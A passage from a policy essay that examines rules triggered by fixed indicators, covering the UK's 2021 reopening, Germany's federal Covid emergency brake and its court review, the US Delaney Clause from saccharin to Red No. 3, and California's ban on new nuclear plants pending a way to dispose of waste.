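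The government also gave reasons for its timing that had nothing to do with the tests. Schools were about to close for the summer, people would spend more time outdoors, and hospitals would be under less pressure than in autumn or winter. These may have been good reasons, since the same wave is easier to manage in July than in December, but they show that ministers were weighing the whole situation and using the tests as a guide to what mattered.

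If Britain had been treated as a single district under the German rule, it would have stayed open in June and been restricted in July, the opposite of what happened. The German limit was 100 cases per 100,000 people a week. In a population of about 67 million, June's 8,000 cases a day come to about 84 per 100,000 a week, and July's more than 40,000 a day come to over 400. Britain had vaccinated far more people by then than Germany had when it chose its threshold, so the threshold would have been a poor guide to the danger to hospitals.

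Some scientists thought the government was moving too soon. Three days before step 4, Haseltine (2021) warned in *The Delta Dilemma* against loosening controls while a more transmissible and apparently more lethal variant was spreading, and doubted that vaccines alone would stop it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later approved of the June delay. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that all four UK governments had learned from earlier lockdowns and gave the vaccination programme time to progress. A longer version of the findings, which Owl (2025) reproduced on a local blog in *Covid Inquiry*, adds that the governments' plans were led by data rather than fixed dates. But the inquiry concluded that their approach in the second half of 2021 carried some risk. Omicron, which arrived that winter, was less severe than earlier variants, yet more than 30,000 people died with Covid between November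 2021 and June 2022. The inquiry thought the results would have been "disastrous" if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines had been less effective.

England's roadmap dealt only with lifting restrictions. It set no conditions for reimposing them, and in July the government said it would do so only as a last resort. Yet imposing restrictions had been the harder decision. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that in the autumn of 2020 the government brought in weak measures despite warnings, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented the longer one in November. The version of the findings that Owl reproduces says that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, repeatedly changed his mind about tougher measures during those weeks.

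### Germany's emergency brake

Germany had a similar problem with delay, which its federal structure made worse. The chancellor and the leaders of the sixteen states agreed on measures at regular conferences, but the states interpreted and applied those agreements differently. Parliament responded with the *Bundesnotbremse*, or federal emergency brake, which took effect on 23 April 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) describes how it worked.

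The indicator was the seven-day incidence, the number of new reported infections per 100,000 people over the past week. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, published it daily for each city and district. If a district's incidence was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the restrictions started on Friday. To end them, the district had to stay below 100 for five consecutive working days. If it did so from Monday to Friday, the restrictions ended on Sunday. Because restrictions took longer to end than to start, a district with an incidence near 100 would not switch back and forth every few days.

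Once the brake applied, members of a household could meet only one person from outside it, and that person's children under 14. People had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., except for work, emergencies and similar reasons, although they could exercise alone outdoors until midnight. The law also restricted shops, restaurants, sport, culture and hotels. States could set stricter rules than the federal law but not more lenient ones.

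The law also set a separate threshold for schools. The Local reported that an early draft would have closed them at an incidence of 200, but that lawmakers were preparing to lower this to 165. Lawmakers could use infection figures to see which districts had passed either number, but to choose between the two they had to decide how much lost schooling to accept in return for fewer infections.

### The quarrel over the indicator

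The incidence counts positive tests, so it depends on how many people get tested as well as how many are infected. If a district finds half of its infections, a reported incidence of 60 means a true one of 120. If it then tests more widely and finds nearly all of them, its reported incidence crosses the threshold even though the virus hasn't spread further. In a small district, one outbreak can also raise the incidence sharply. In a district of 50,000 people, 20 cases at a factory add 40 to the incidence, even if there is hardly any infection elsewhere.

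The incidence also counts every case equally, regardless of who is infected. A hundred cases among schoolchildren put much less strain on hospitals than a hundred among unvaccinated pensioners. When the brake took effect, only 6.9 percent of the population had received two doses. As that share grew, an incidence of 100 would mean fewer seriously ill people, but the threshold stayed at 100. The law did let the government change the rules for vaccinated and recovered people, and on 8 May the government exempted them from several restrictions, including the curfew.

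Hospital admissions are closer to the harm the law was meant to prevent, but they rise later. If infections double every two weeks and a threshold based on admissions is crossed two weeks after one based on cases, the restrictions start with twice as many people infected. Lawmakers preferred the incidence because it gave the earliest warning and because anyone could look it up and understand it. They also regarded a high incidence as a sign that local health offices could no longer trace infected people's contacts.

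When the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the law, it asked medical and scientific organisations whether the incidence reflected the spread of the virus in a district, whether an incidence of 100 was a useful warning that hospitals or contact tracing would be overwhelmed, and whether another indicator would work better.

### The court's ruling

The Federal Constitutional Court had registered 301 proceedings against the law by 31 July, according to its *Pending proceedings concerning the Fourth Civil Protection Act* (2021). One complaint came from twelve individuals and a civil liberties group, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which explains in *Curfews in the Corona Emergency Brake Act* that it objected only to the brake's curfew. The court had refused in May to suspend the curfew while it considered the case.

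On 19 November 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints about the curfew and the limits on meeting people. It held that parliament was entitled to choose incidence as the indicator and 100 as the threshold. Because scientific knowledge was still uncertain and lives were at stake, the judges asked only whether parliament's assessment was tenable on the information it had in April, not whether these were the best choices. The court applied the same test to school closures in a companion case, *School closures were permissible on the basis of the information available* (2021).

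In *Field v. Clark*, the American importers had argued that Congress left too much to the President. The German court faced almost the opposite question, whether parliament had left too little to officials, since nobody looked at individual cases before the restrictions applied. It accepted that a law of this kind gives people fewer opportunities to defend themselves than a decision by an authority would. But they could still ask an ordinary court to declare that a restriction did not apply to them, and in an epidemic the realistic alternative was a general order by the executive, which would have taken no more account of individual circumstances.

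The court also recognised that automatic restrictions were a heavier burden in one respect, because nobody could avoid them by taking their own precautions. It weighed this against the fact that the restrictions applied only in districts above the threshold and ended when infections fell, and that the whole law expired after about two months. It still warned that a government may consider extensive curfews only in situations of extreme danger.

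### What the brake achieved

The restrictions last applied anywhere in Germany on 11 June, nineteen days before the law was due to expire. Within seven weeks, infections had fallen far enough in every district for the restrictions to end, but it is hard to say how much the brake contributed. Vaccination was speeding up and people were spending more time outdoors. Almost all the states had also introduced their own limits on meeting people, and some places already had curfews. Before parliament passed the federal law, The Local reported the first signs of a rapid decline in infections in Hamburg, which had a curfew.

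Researchers can try to get round this by comparing districts just above the threshold of 100 with those just below it, but districts below the line often had similar state restrictions. The brake also took effect just after a run of high readings, some of which came from short outbreaks that would have died down anyway. In the factory example, the incidence drops by 40 once those 20 cases are more than a week old, whether or not there is a curfew. In a simple comparison of infections before and after the brake, that fall would look like an effect of the brake.

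Until it expired on 30 June, the trigger dealt with uneven application, since a state government could no longer wait once a district had crossed the threshold. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake* (2021) reports that by late November some regions had more than 1,000 infections per 100,000 people in a week, ten times the old threshold. The new federal government had not yet taken office, and politicians were still reluctant to order another national lockdown.

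## The Delaney Clause, a ban that follows from a finding of cancer

The Delaney Clause, part of US food law, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however little of it people would eat. Congress passed the clause for food additives in 1958 and extended it to colourings in 1960. The clause has no expiry date, unlike Germany's emergency brake, which expired after ten weeks, before the science behind it could change much. In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to ban Red No. 3, a food dye that the agency considered safe.

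### How the clause works

By default, nobody may use a food additive or colouring until FDA approves it. For most dangers, FDA requires "a reasonable certainty of no harm", the general safety standard stated in its order on Red No. 3, *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025). In applying this standard, the agency considers how much of the substance people will consume and how far it can rely on animal experiments.

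For cancer, the clause removes this weighing. If FDA finds that an additive causes cancer in people or in any animal, the agency must refuse approval or revoke an approval it has already given. JD Supra's *The Changing Landscape of U.S. Food Additive Regulation*, a law-firm summary, calls this a "hazard-based override" of a risk-based standard. A hazard is the ability to do harm at some dose, while risk is the chance of harm at the dose people actually get.

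The indicator is therefore the result of animal tests and human studies, and the threshold is cancer at any dose. FDA can use its judgement in deciding whether a test was suitable and whether the additive caused the tumours, but once it finds that the additive causes cancer, it must impose the ban.

### Why Congress left FDA no discretion

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, insisted on the clause before the House voted on the 1958 law. Samuels reports in *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* that Delaney's wife had cancer at the time. Congress explained its reasons more fully in 1960, when it debated colourings. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviews that debate at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

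The main witness was Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included the FDA. He told a House committee that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer, so his officials would have no basis for setting one. He said scientists should decide whether a substance had caused cancer in test animals, but once they had decided, "the limits of judgment have been reached". He added that people already took in some carcinogens they couldn't avoid, which made it more important not to add others on purpose.

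Industry representatives and some scientists disagreed. Some told the committee that safe doses existed. Others wanted the ban to cover only amounts that people might realistically eat, or wanted to let a group of scientists approve a minute quantity. The committee rejected all these proposals because they would weaken the clause.

Flemming also said that if the science changed, his department would ask Congress for the power to set safe doses, and elected representatives would examine the evidence. Congress thus removed FDA's discretion mainly because it thought nobody had the knowledge to use it well. That differs from the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which a government knows what its actions will do but is tempted to abandon its plan. Better knowledge weakens Flemming's argument but does not remove that temptation.

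### Finer instruments and more tests

In the late 1950s, chemists could typically detect a contaminant in food at about one part per million, or one gram in a tonne. By the late 1970s, they could detect many substances at one part per billion and some at one part per trillion, or one gram in a million tonnes.

This mattered because the law's definition of a food additive includes anything that can reasonably be expected to become part of a food, such as chemicals that seep out of packaging. In 1958, one part per billion of a chemical in a drink was almost undetectable. Twenty years later laboratories could measure it, and FDA had to decide whether it was an additive. In a 1979 case about acrylonitrile, a chemical in plastic bottles, a court told FDA it could leave a substance out of the definition if the amount entering food was negligible. The D.C. Circuit later noted that nobody in that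 case had argued that acrylonitrile caused cancer.

Better instruments had an even more direct effect on livestock drugs. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), in the magazine Regulation, describes an exception under which farmers may give animals a carcinogenic drug if approved tests find no residue of it in the food. A more sensitive test can therefore make the same meat illegal. In the early 1970s, for example, new tests found traces in beef liver of DES, a hormone farmers used to fatten cattle.

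Scientists were also testing many more substances. According to figures from the cosmetics industry, they knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The industry's list of animal carcinogens included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein. The D.C. Circuit found this less surprising than the industry suggested, since witnesses in 1960 had already named eggs, milk and other common foods. The food additive law also exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe, with special provision for those in use before 1958.

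The number of known animal carcinogens grew partly because of how the tests work. Suppose an additive gives cancer to one person in 10,000, or 20,000 people in a population of 200 million. If rats are equally sensitive, a test that gives 50 rats the human dose has only about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a case. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, giving the rats a thousand times as much should produce about five cases. Testers therefore use very high doses to avoid missing a danger. But a high dose can also cause cancer through a process that never starts at the amounts people eat, and the clause bans the additive in either case.

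### Congress makes an exception for saccharin

In March 1977 FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin. A person would have had to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to consume a comparable amount. FDA had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, so the decision would have left Americans with no artificial sweetener. Many dieters and people with diabetes protested.

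In November 1977 Congress suspended the ban for eighteen months and required a warning label instead, then repeatedly extended the suspension. Later research indicated that the tumours arose from a process in the rat bladder that did not apply to people, and in 2000 Congress dropped the warning label.

This was close to the procedure Flemming had described, in which elected representatives would reconsider the rule when its results seemed wrong. But Congress acted before scientists had settled whether saccharin was dangerous, and it left the clause in force for everything else. Millions of people wanted saccharin, and few carcinogenic additives have so many defenders.

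### FDA tries to exempt trivial risks

FDA next tried to create an exception of its own. In June 1985 its commissioner, Frank Young, rejected a petition from the consumer group Public Citizen to ban ten dyes. The Pink Sheet's *FDA May Apply De Minimis Concept to Review Ten Color Additives* reported that he told the group FDA could approve a dye that had caused cancer in animals if the risk to people was insignificant. The *de minimis* concept in the title is the legal principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

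In August 1986 FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, although it accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. FDA proposed to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial.

If all 240 million Americans at the time had used the red dye at the assumed rate, it would have caused at most about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. The orange dye would have had roughly a one in 80 chance of causing a single case. The court compared these risks with that of eating one peanut containing the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, every 250 days. The lifetime risk from the peanuts is one in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye.

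Public Citizen sued, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled against FDA "with some reluctance". American courts usually presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the judges concluded that Congress had been that rigid here. Congress had told FDA to weigh many factors for other dangers but had set a plain conditional rule for cancer. The House committee had also heard and rejected a proposal very similar to FDA's.

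After the lawsuit began, FDA also argued that "induce cancer in man or animal" referred to a regulatory judgement and meant more than an observation in laboratory animals. Under this reading, a dye could cause cancer in rats without "inducing cancer" under the law. Schelling had predicted that parties who regret a commitment would look for this kind of reinterpretation. The court rejected FDA's reading because the agency had already found that the dyes caused cancer in the ordinary sense of the words.

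The court recognised that its reading could make people less safe. A manufacturer that cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million may switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and carries twice the risk, one in 10 million. The judges thought the time might have come for FDA to ask Congress for relief, but they would not grant it themselves.

FDA had more success when it stayed within the clause's wording. In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit upheld FDA's approval of Green No. 5, a dye that contained traces of a carcinogenic impurity. FDA had tested the whole dye and found that it didn't cause cancer, so it had never made the finding that requires a ban.

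### Pesticide residues leave the clause

The clause also covered some pesticide residues. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a limit for each pesticide on raw crops by weighing its risks against its benefits. Residues in processed food counted as additives only if they exceeded the limit for the raw crop.

Suppose a pesticide that causes cancer in animals had a limit of 1 part per million on fresh tomatoes, and turning the tomatoes into paste raised the concentration to 3. The clause would forbid EPA to approve the residue in the paste. But paste with 0.9 parts per million would be legal, as would a fresh tomato with the same amount. Whether a residue was legal depended on how processing changed its concentration, and had little to do with how much of the pesticide people ate in total.

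EPA tried to exempt trivial risks, as FDA had, and in 1992 the Ninth Circuit appeals court refused to allow it. This time the problem affected farmers and food companies across the country, and in 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act. The act took pesticide residues out of the clause and applied one standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, to both raw and processed food. The change gave up less protection than it might seem, because the clause had always allowed carcinogenic residues that stayed within the limit for the raw crop.

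### Red No. 3

Red No. 3, also called erythrosine, is a cherry-red dye used in sweets, icing and some medicines. For decades, its legal status depended on whether people swallowed it or put it on their skin.

| Year | Food and swallowed medicines | Cosmetics and medicines for the skin |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Provisional approval | Provisional approval |
| 1969 | Permanent approval | Still provisional |
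| 1990 | No change | FDA lets the approval lapse because of tumours in rats |
| 2025 | FDA revokes the approval, from January 2027 for food and January 2028 for medicines | Already banned |

The evidence came from two lifetime feeding studies that Borzelleca and colleagues published together in 1987. Male rats developed thyroid tumours. The highest dose was 4 percent of their diet, or about 2,000 milligrams of dye per kilogram of body weight a day, given that a rat eats very roughly 5 percent of its body weight daily. FDA estimates that the people who consume the most dye take in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 8,000 times less.

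The dye appears to cause tumours indirectly, by raising a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The extra hormone makes thyroid cells multiply, and some of the growths become tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive to this than people, and studies have not found that the dye consistently changes people's hormone levels. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not develop cancer from it. In male rats, the highest dose that had no effect on thyroid hormones was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram, about 143 times the highest human intake. FDA gives this margin as 210, which does not match its own figures.

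In the 1980s FDA repeatedly extended the provisional approval of Red No. 3 for cosmetics while it considered whether the Delaney Clause covered a substance that caused tumours only by disturbing the thyroid. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit left that question open because FDA had not yet made a finding. By 1990 the agency had concluded that the dye caused cancer in rats, and it ended the cosmetic uses, including lipstick, but still allowed the dye in food.

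The clause applied to both uses, but the procedure for ending approval differed. FDA could end the provisional approval by not extending it, as it did in 1990. The permanent approval would stay in force until FDA revoked it, and the agency didn't begin that process. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned FDA in 2008. In 2022 it filed a formal petition to repeal the dye's approval, joined by twenty other organisations and three individuals. Samuels notes that FDA was still considering that petition when California passed its own ban on the dye in food in October 2023.

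FDA granted the petition in January 2025, 35 years after its finding of cancer in rats. A mandatory rule therefore still needs someone to invoke it. If Red No. 3 had been dangerous to people, they would have remained exposed for those 35 years despite the clause. Congress had specified what FDA must do after a finding but had not set a deadline for reviewing existing approvals.

The decision also shows that a mandatory rule can force officials to act when they see no need to. In the same order that banned the dye, FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. In its public bulletin, FDA attributed the tumours to "a hormonal mechanism that occurs in male rats" and added that there was no evidence of the dye causing cancer in people. Samuels reports that the agency went further in its press release and stated that the mechanism does not occur in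 humans. FDA was more cautious in the order itself, where it described the tumours as "of limited relevance to humans" and acknowledged that nobody has determined the exact mechanism.

Several commenters on the petition argued that FDA could use its scientific judgement to keep the dye, because it does not damage DNA directly. FDA agreed about the science but replied that the clause applies to both direct and indirect causes of cancer. It also refused to convene an advisory committee, on the grounds that nobody seriously disputed that the dye caused cancer in male rats.

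### The case for the clause

Banning a safe dye by mistake does very little harm. Delaney told Congress that colourings had no value "except so-called eye appeal", and other members expected people to manage without the carcinogenic ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a dye does the public 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous one on the market does 1,000. A ban is then worthwhile if more than one in a thousand of the dyes that cause cancer in animals are also dangerous to people. This argument is much weaker for saccharin, which many people valued, and it fails if the replacement is more harmful.

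The clause also leaves manufacturers less room to argue for favourable assumptions, because it depends only on whether an animal developed cancer. Estimates of human risk rely on assumptions where data are missing, and the D.C. Circuit noted that choosing between those assumptions is partly a matter of policy. The cosmetics industry's trade association produced one of the two risk estimates for Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. Under a rule that allowed trivial risks, FDA would have to settle disputes over these assumptions for every additive, often using data from the company that wanted to sell it.

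Small risks can also add up. Under FDA's proposed limit of one in a million, each approved dye could cause as many as 240 cancers over the lifetimes of 240 million people, and a hundred such dyes could cause 24,000. However, the D.C. Circuit calculated that a person would need exposure to more than 2,000 such chemicals to reach a hundredth of the average male smoker's risk.

A plain condition also helps outsiders enforce the law. The groups that petitioned against Red No. 3 only had to show that it caused cancer in rats, which FDA had accepted in 1990. Under the general safety standard, they would have had to overturn the agency's judgement that the dye was safe, and they would probably have lost. Whether that counts in favour of the clause depends on how much one trusts FDA. According to Samuels, FDA and other critics argue that a strictly literal reading of the clause undermines trust in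 the regulatory system. Samuels wants Congress to update the law.

Congress could correct the clause's mistakes, as Flemming intended, but it has done so only where many people stood to lose. It acted within a year to keep saccharin on the market, and it eventually exempted pesticides from the clause. It left the rule for colourings alone after the 1987 decision, even though the judges had come close to inviting a change.

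### The clause in 2026

FDA (2026) applied the clause again on 9 November 2026, when it revoked permission to use methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in animals, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables, with effect from 11 January 2027. As with Red No. 3, the agency was responding to a petition from environmental and health groups. In 1985 it had approved another use of the same chemical by arguing that the risk was trivial.

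FDA is also considering changes to the rules about which substances need its approval. Makers of food packaging can already avoid full approval for a chemical if very little of it reaches the food, unless it has been shown to cause cancer. According to Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule*, a proposal of August 2026 would extend this exemption to substances that companies add directly to food. In *FDA’s Worrisome Proposal on Toxins in Food Additives*, the legal scholar Farber (2026) considers parts of the proposal reasonable but warns that one provision could expand the use of toxic additives. The public can comment until 9 December 2026.

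The *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted that April, would exclude "common food ingredients" from the definition of a food additive. These are ingredients that people ordinarily ate as food by 1 January 1958. The Delaney Clause applies only to food additives, so it would not apply to these ingredients even if a later test found that they caused cancer in rats.

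## California's ban on new nuclear plants until waste can be disposed of

Since 1976, California has barred new nuclear power plants until its Energy Commission finds that there is a demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of their waste. This reverses the approach of the Delaney Clause, under which a finding leads to a ban. California's commission has never made the required finding, and the United States still has no permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. In 2026 the legislature considered exempting newer reactor designs but ordered a study instead.

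### The condition

The legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces the ban, which is section 25524.2 of California's Public Resources Code. The Energy Commission, which licenses the state's large power plants, may not approve a new nuclear fission plant until two things have happened:

1. The commission has found that "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it.
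2. The commission has reported this finding and its reasons to the legislature, and 100 legislative days have passed without either house voting to reject it.

If one house rejects the finding, the commission must reconsider the question. If the commission reaches the same conclusion, only a statute passed by both houses can overturn it, so one house alone can delay a finding but not block it permanently.

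High-level waste includes spent reactor fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Only permanent disposal meets the condition, but a disposal site does not have to be open when the commission makes its finding. This makes the condition somewhat easier to meet than people often assume. For example, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) describes the ban as lasting until the federal government finds a place to store the fuel permanently.

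The law does not define "demonstrated". In early 1978 supporters of a planned plant argued that the condition had in substance been met. They cited an American Physical Society study, which had concluded that the remaining uncertainties about disposal did not justify delaying nuclear power. Most of the commission's members disagreed, because no federal agency had approved a method.

### A milder alternative to Proposition 15

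The legislature passed the ban as an alternative to Proposition 15, an initiative on the June 1976 ballot. It would never have taken effect if voters had adopted the initiative.

| | Proposition 15 | The legislature's version |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants | Limited to 60% of licensed power after one year unless federal limits on accident liability end; further cuts of 10% a year after five years unless the legislature is satisfied about safety and waste | Diablo Canyon and San Onofre reactors exempt |
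| New plants | Barred unless similar conditions are met | Barred until the commission's finding takes effect |
| Who judges waste disposal | The legislature, by a two-thirds vote | A federal agency approves a method, and the commission makes the finding |

Voters rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5 to 32.5 percent. Pacific Gas and Electric opposed the initiative, and its analysis *California's Proposition 15* concludes that voters apparently found it too drastic. The campaign against it had warned of higher costs and job losses if existing plants closed, but the legislature's version did not apply to those plants.

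The ban also spared legislators from deciding whether nuclear waste was safe. A committee of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, called the disposal problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning" and asked only that the federal government choose a method. Someone who expected this to happen soon could see the ban as a short pause, while someone who doubted it could expect the ban to last. Karnofsky later hoped for this kind of agreement on AI, though California's law prohibits new plants by default.

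In the late 1970s, a short pause seemed possible. The commission expected a disposal method no sooner than the mid-1980s, and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who supported the law, thought it could easily take until the 1990s. A new plant needed 12 to 14 years of planning, so a pause until the mid-1980s might have had little effect if utilities had kept planning during it.

The law let the commission process applications while the ban was in force, but a utility had to spend a great deal before it knew whether it could build. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had spent at least $10 million on one project before it filed the first notice. A company that doubted the federal timetable had good reason to stop planning, which would turn a short ban into a much longer delay.

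### The finding of January 1978

The 1976 legislation required the commission to report by 16 January 1978 on whether it could make the finding. This would help it decide whether to recommend an exemption for a plant already in planning. On 25 January the commission concluded that it could not make the finding.

The plant was Sundesert, which San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build near Blythe. The company abandoned it that year after spending about $100 million. Enright (1979), a federal judge in San Diego, examined why in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. The board had listed the company's failure to get an exemption as one reason, but state officials blamed its failure to get a rate increase to pay for construction. Enright found it substantially likely that the project would have gone ahead without the nuclear laws.

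Three utilities asked the commission to reconsider its conclusion. It refused in March 1978, in an order that Ryan (1978) passed on to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition Relating to Nuclear Reprocessing*. The January conclusion was only advisory, the commission explained, and it expected important developments soon. It promised to investigate whether the finding had become possible as federal agencies completed steps such as these:

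- environmental standards for waste disposal, in 1978–79;
- criteria for the waste and for the design of a repository, in 1978–79;
- environmental impact statements, by the early 1980s;
- an experimental underground facility, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, by the mid-1980s.

This list showed utilities roughly what progress would look like, but completing a step only obliged the commission to investigate. The law set no deadline for a final decision and required no regular reports after January 1978. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the commission has not made the finding since, and the NRC has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists.

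### Why the Supreme Court upheld the ban

The utilities also argued in court that Congress had given the federal government sole control of nuclear safety, so a state could not ban plants because of their waste. Judge Enright agreed in 1979, as did another federal trial judge in 1980, but an appeals court reversed both decisions.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the ban could stand. Seven of them reasoned that a ban based on safety would be invalid because the federal government controls nuclear safety, but that states decide which kinds of power plant they need and can afford. California said it was worried about cost. Reactors stored spent fuel in pools that were filling up, and without a permanent method of disposal nobody could estimate what the waste would cost or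 whether plants would have to close for lack of space.

The utilities doubted that California's real reason was economic, since the text of Proposition 15 referred to harm to people and land. Enright had warned that a state could evade federal law by inventing an economic purpose for any safety rule. The Supreme Court accepted California's stated purpose anyway, because inquiries into legislators' motives are unreliable and the state could have refused each plant on economic grounds. Justices Blackmun and Stevens would have upheld the ban even if California had passed it out of fear of a meltdown.

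The economic argument depended on California leaving the safety of disposal to the federal government. Proposition 15 would have had the state judge disposal methods itself, but the 1976 law bans new plants until a federal agency approves one. If the legislature had tried to make the condition more independent by setting its own safety test for a repository, it would have risked having the whole law struck down.

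### A condition that depends on the federal government

In the cattle example, the exporting country wants its trade back and can work to eliminate the plague. In California, neither a utility that wants to build a nuclear plant nor the Energy Commission can approve a disposal method or open a repository. Both have to wait for the federal government, which has no need to satisfy California's condition.

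Federal law required the government to start collecting spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent repository, but the project ran into lawsuits, technical problems, poor management, licensing delays and rising costs. Nevada fought it for decades, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application. *Will another community take San Onofre's nuclear waste?* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the spent fuel from the closed San Onofre plant is still in steel and concrete canisters beside the beach.

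The law also gives opponents of nuclear power a reason to oppose repositories. Someone who wants no new reactors in California can help keep the ban in place by fighting a disposal site in Nevada, then cite the lack of a site as proof that the waste problem remains unsolved. The 1976 law did nothing to guard against this incentive. The opposition to Yucca Mountain does not show that anyone acted on it, since Nevadans had their own reasons to refuse the country's waste.

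The federal government could also satisfy part of the condition too easily. In April 1982 the Senate voted, without debate, to declare that a new nuclear waste act met any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology and facilities, even though no repository existed and spent fuel was still piling up in pools. The House removed the declaration to avoid affecting California's court case, and the final act did not include it. If the declaration had become law, it might have ended California's ban without any change in the waste problem.

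Lifting California's ban therefore depends on a federal decision, which can come too early or too late. The law provides some protection against premature approval, because the Energy Commission must also find that the technology exists and has been demonstrated. It does not address endless delay. The legislature could have required the commission to report every few years, or required a new vote on the ban if the federal government missed its 1998 deadline.

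### Unsolved problem or permanent ban?

Defenders of the law argue that it is working as intended. Haakon Williams, director of the advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap, says in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that lifting the ban has always depended on a safe method of disposal, and that the country is no closer to one after fifty years. On this view, the ban's length is evidence that waste disposal is a hard problem. Williams emphasizes safety, although the Supreme Court upheld the law as an economic measure.

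Critics think the condition has become an excuse. In *Ensuring Power Reliability in California*, Lambermont (2026) calls the law a "de facto ban" that used waste as a "cudgel" against all future plants. In 1976, voters rejected tighter limits on nuclear power by two to one, and the legislature then presented its own law as conditional. Lambermont argues that the industry stores spent fuel safely at sites across the country and could greatly reduce the amount by reprocessing it, which no American company does commercially.

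The economic fear behind the law has partly faded. Federal studies in the early 1980s warned that full storage pools could force reactors to close, but California's three closed nuclear plants shut for other reasons. Humboldt Bay shut down for refuelling in 1976 and never restarted because of earthquake risk and cost, Rancho Seco closed in 1989 after a local referendum, and San Onofre closed for good in 2013 after new steam generators failed. The uncertainty about cost remains. Opponents of new plants point out that nobody can work out a reactor's full cost without knowing how long someone will have to store, guard and move its fuel.

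The law also treats similar waste differently depending on which plant produces it. Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, can keep producing spent fuel because its reactors are exempt. The legislature has extended its operation to 2030, and the NRC has licensed it until 2045. Ballotpedia's *California Nuclear Waste Regulation Initiative (2016)* describes an attempt to apply the condition to Diablo Canyon, which failed in 2015 for lack of signatures. The claim that the waste itself is intolerable can't justify the exemption, but an economic argument can, because a company loses much more by closing a plant it has already built than by not starting one.

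It is unclear how many plants the ban has prevented. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, estimated in 2022 that restrictions would cost California up to $12 billion in investment between 2020 and 2040. But in a March 2026 Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, said no California utility had "the slightest interest" in building more reactors, because they are expensive and inflexible. If he is right, repealing the ban would have little effect.

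### The repeal bills and the study of 2026

The arguments over repeal have mostly taken place in the state legislature. In 1983, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether states were misusing their power over nuclear plants, so a new lawsuit on the same grounds would have to overcome that decision.

A 2008 bill to replace the ban with a prohibition on plants in earthquake-prone areas died in committee, and later attempts to exempt small reactors also failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025). One of these bills, AB 305, had its committee hearing postponed in April 2025 and died the following January without a vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025).

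Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, a Democrat, tried again in February 2026 with AB 2647, which would have exempted reactor designs that the NRC had licensed since 2005. The Davis Vanguard (2026) reported that groups including the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this would allow conventional reactors as well as small and advanced ones. On 16 April, four days before the first committee hearing, an amendment replaced the exemption with a request for a study. The Committee to Bridge the Gap welcomed the change as a defeat for the bill.

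The revised bill passed its final Assembly vote 71 to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess the possible role of new nuclear plants, including their cost, their safety and what would happen to their waste. The commission must also recommend changes to state law, including to the ban. Opponents had complained that the study would be rushed and biased, and legislators responded by adding six months and requiring an estimate of security costs.

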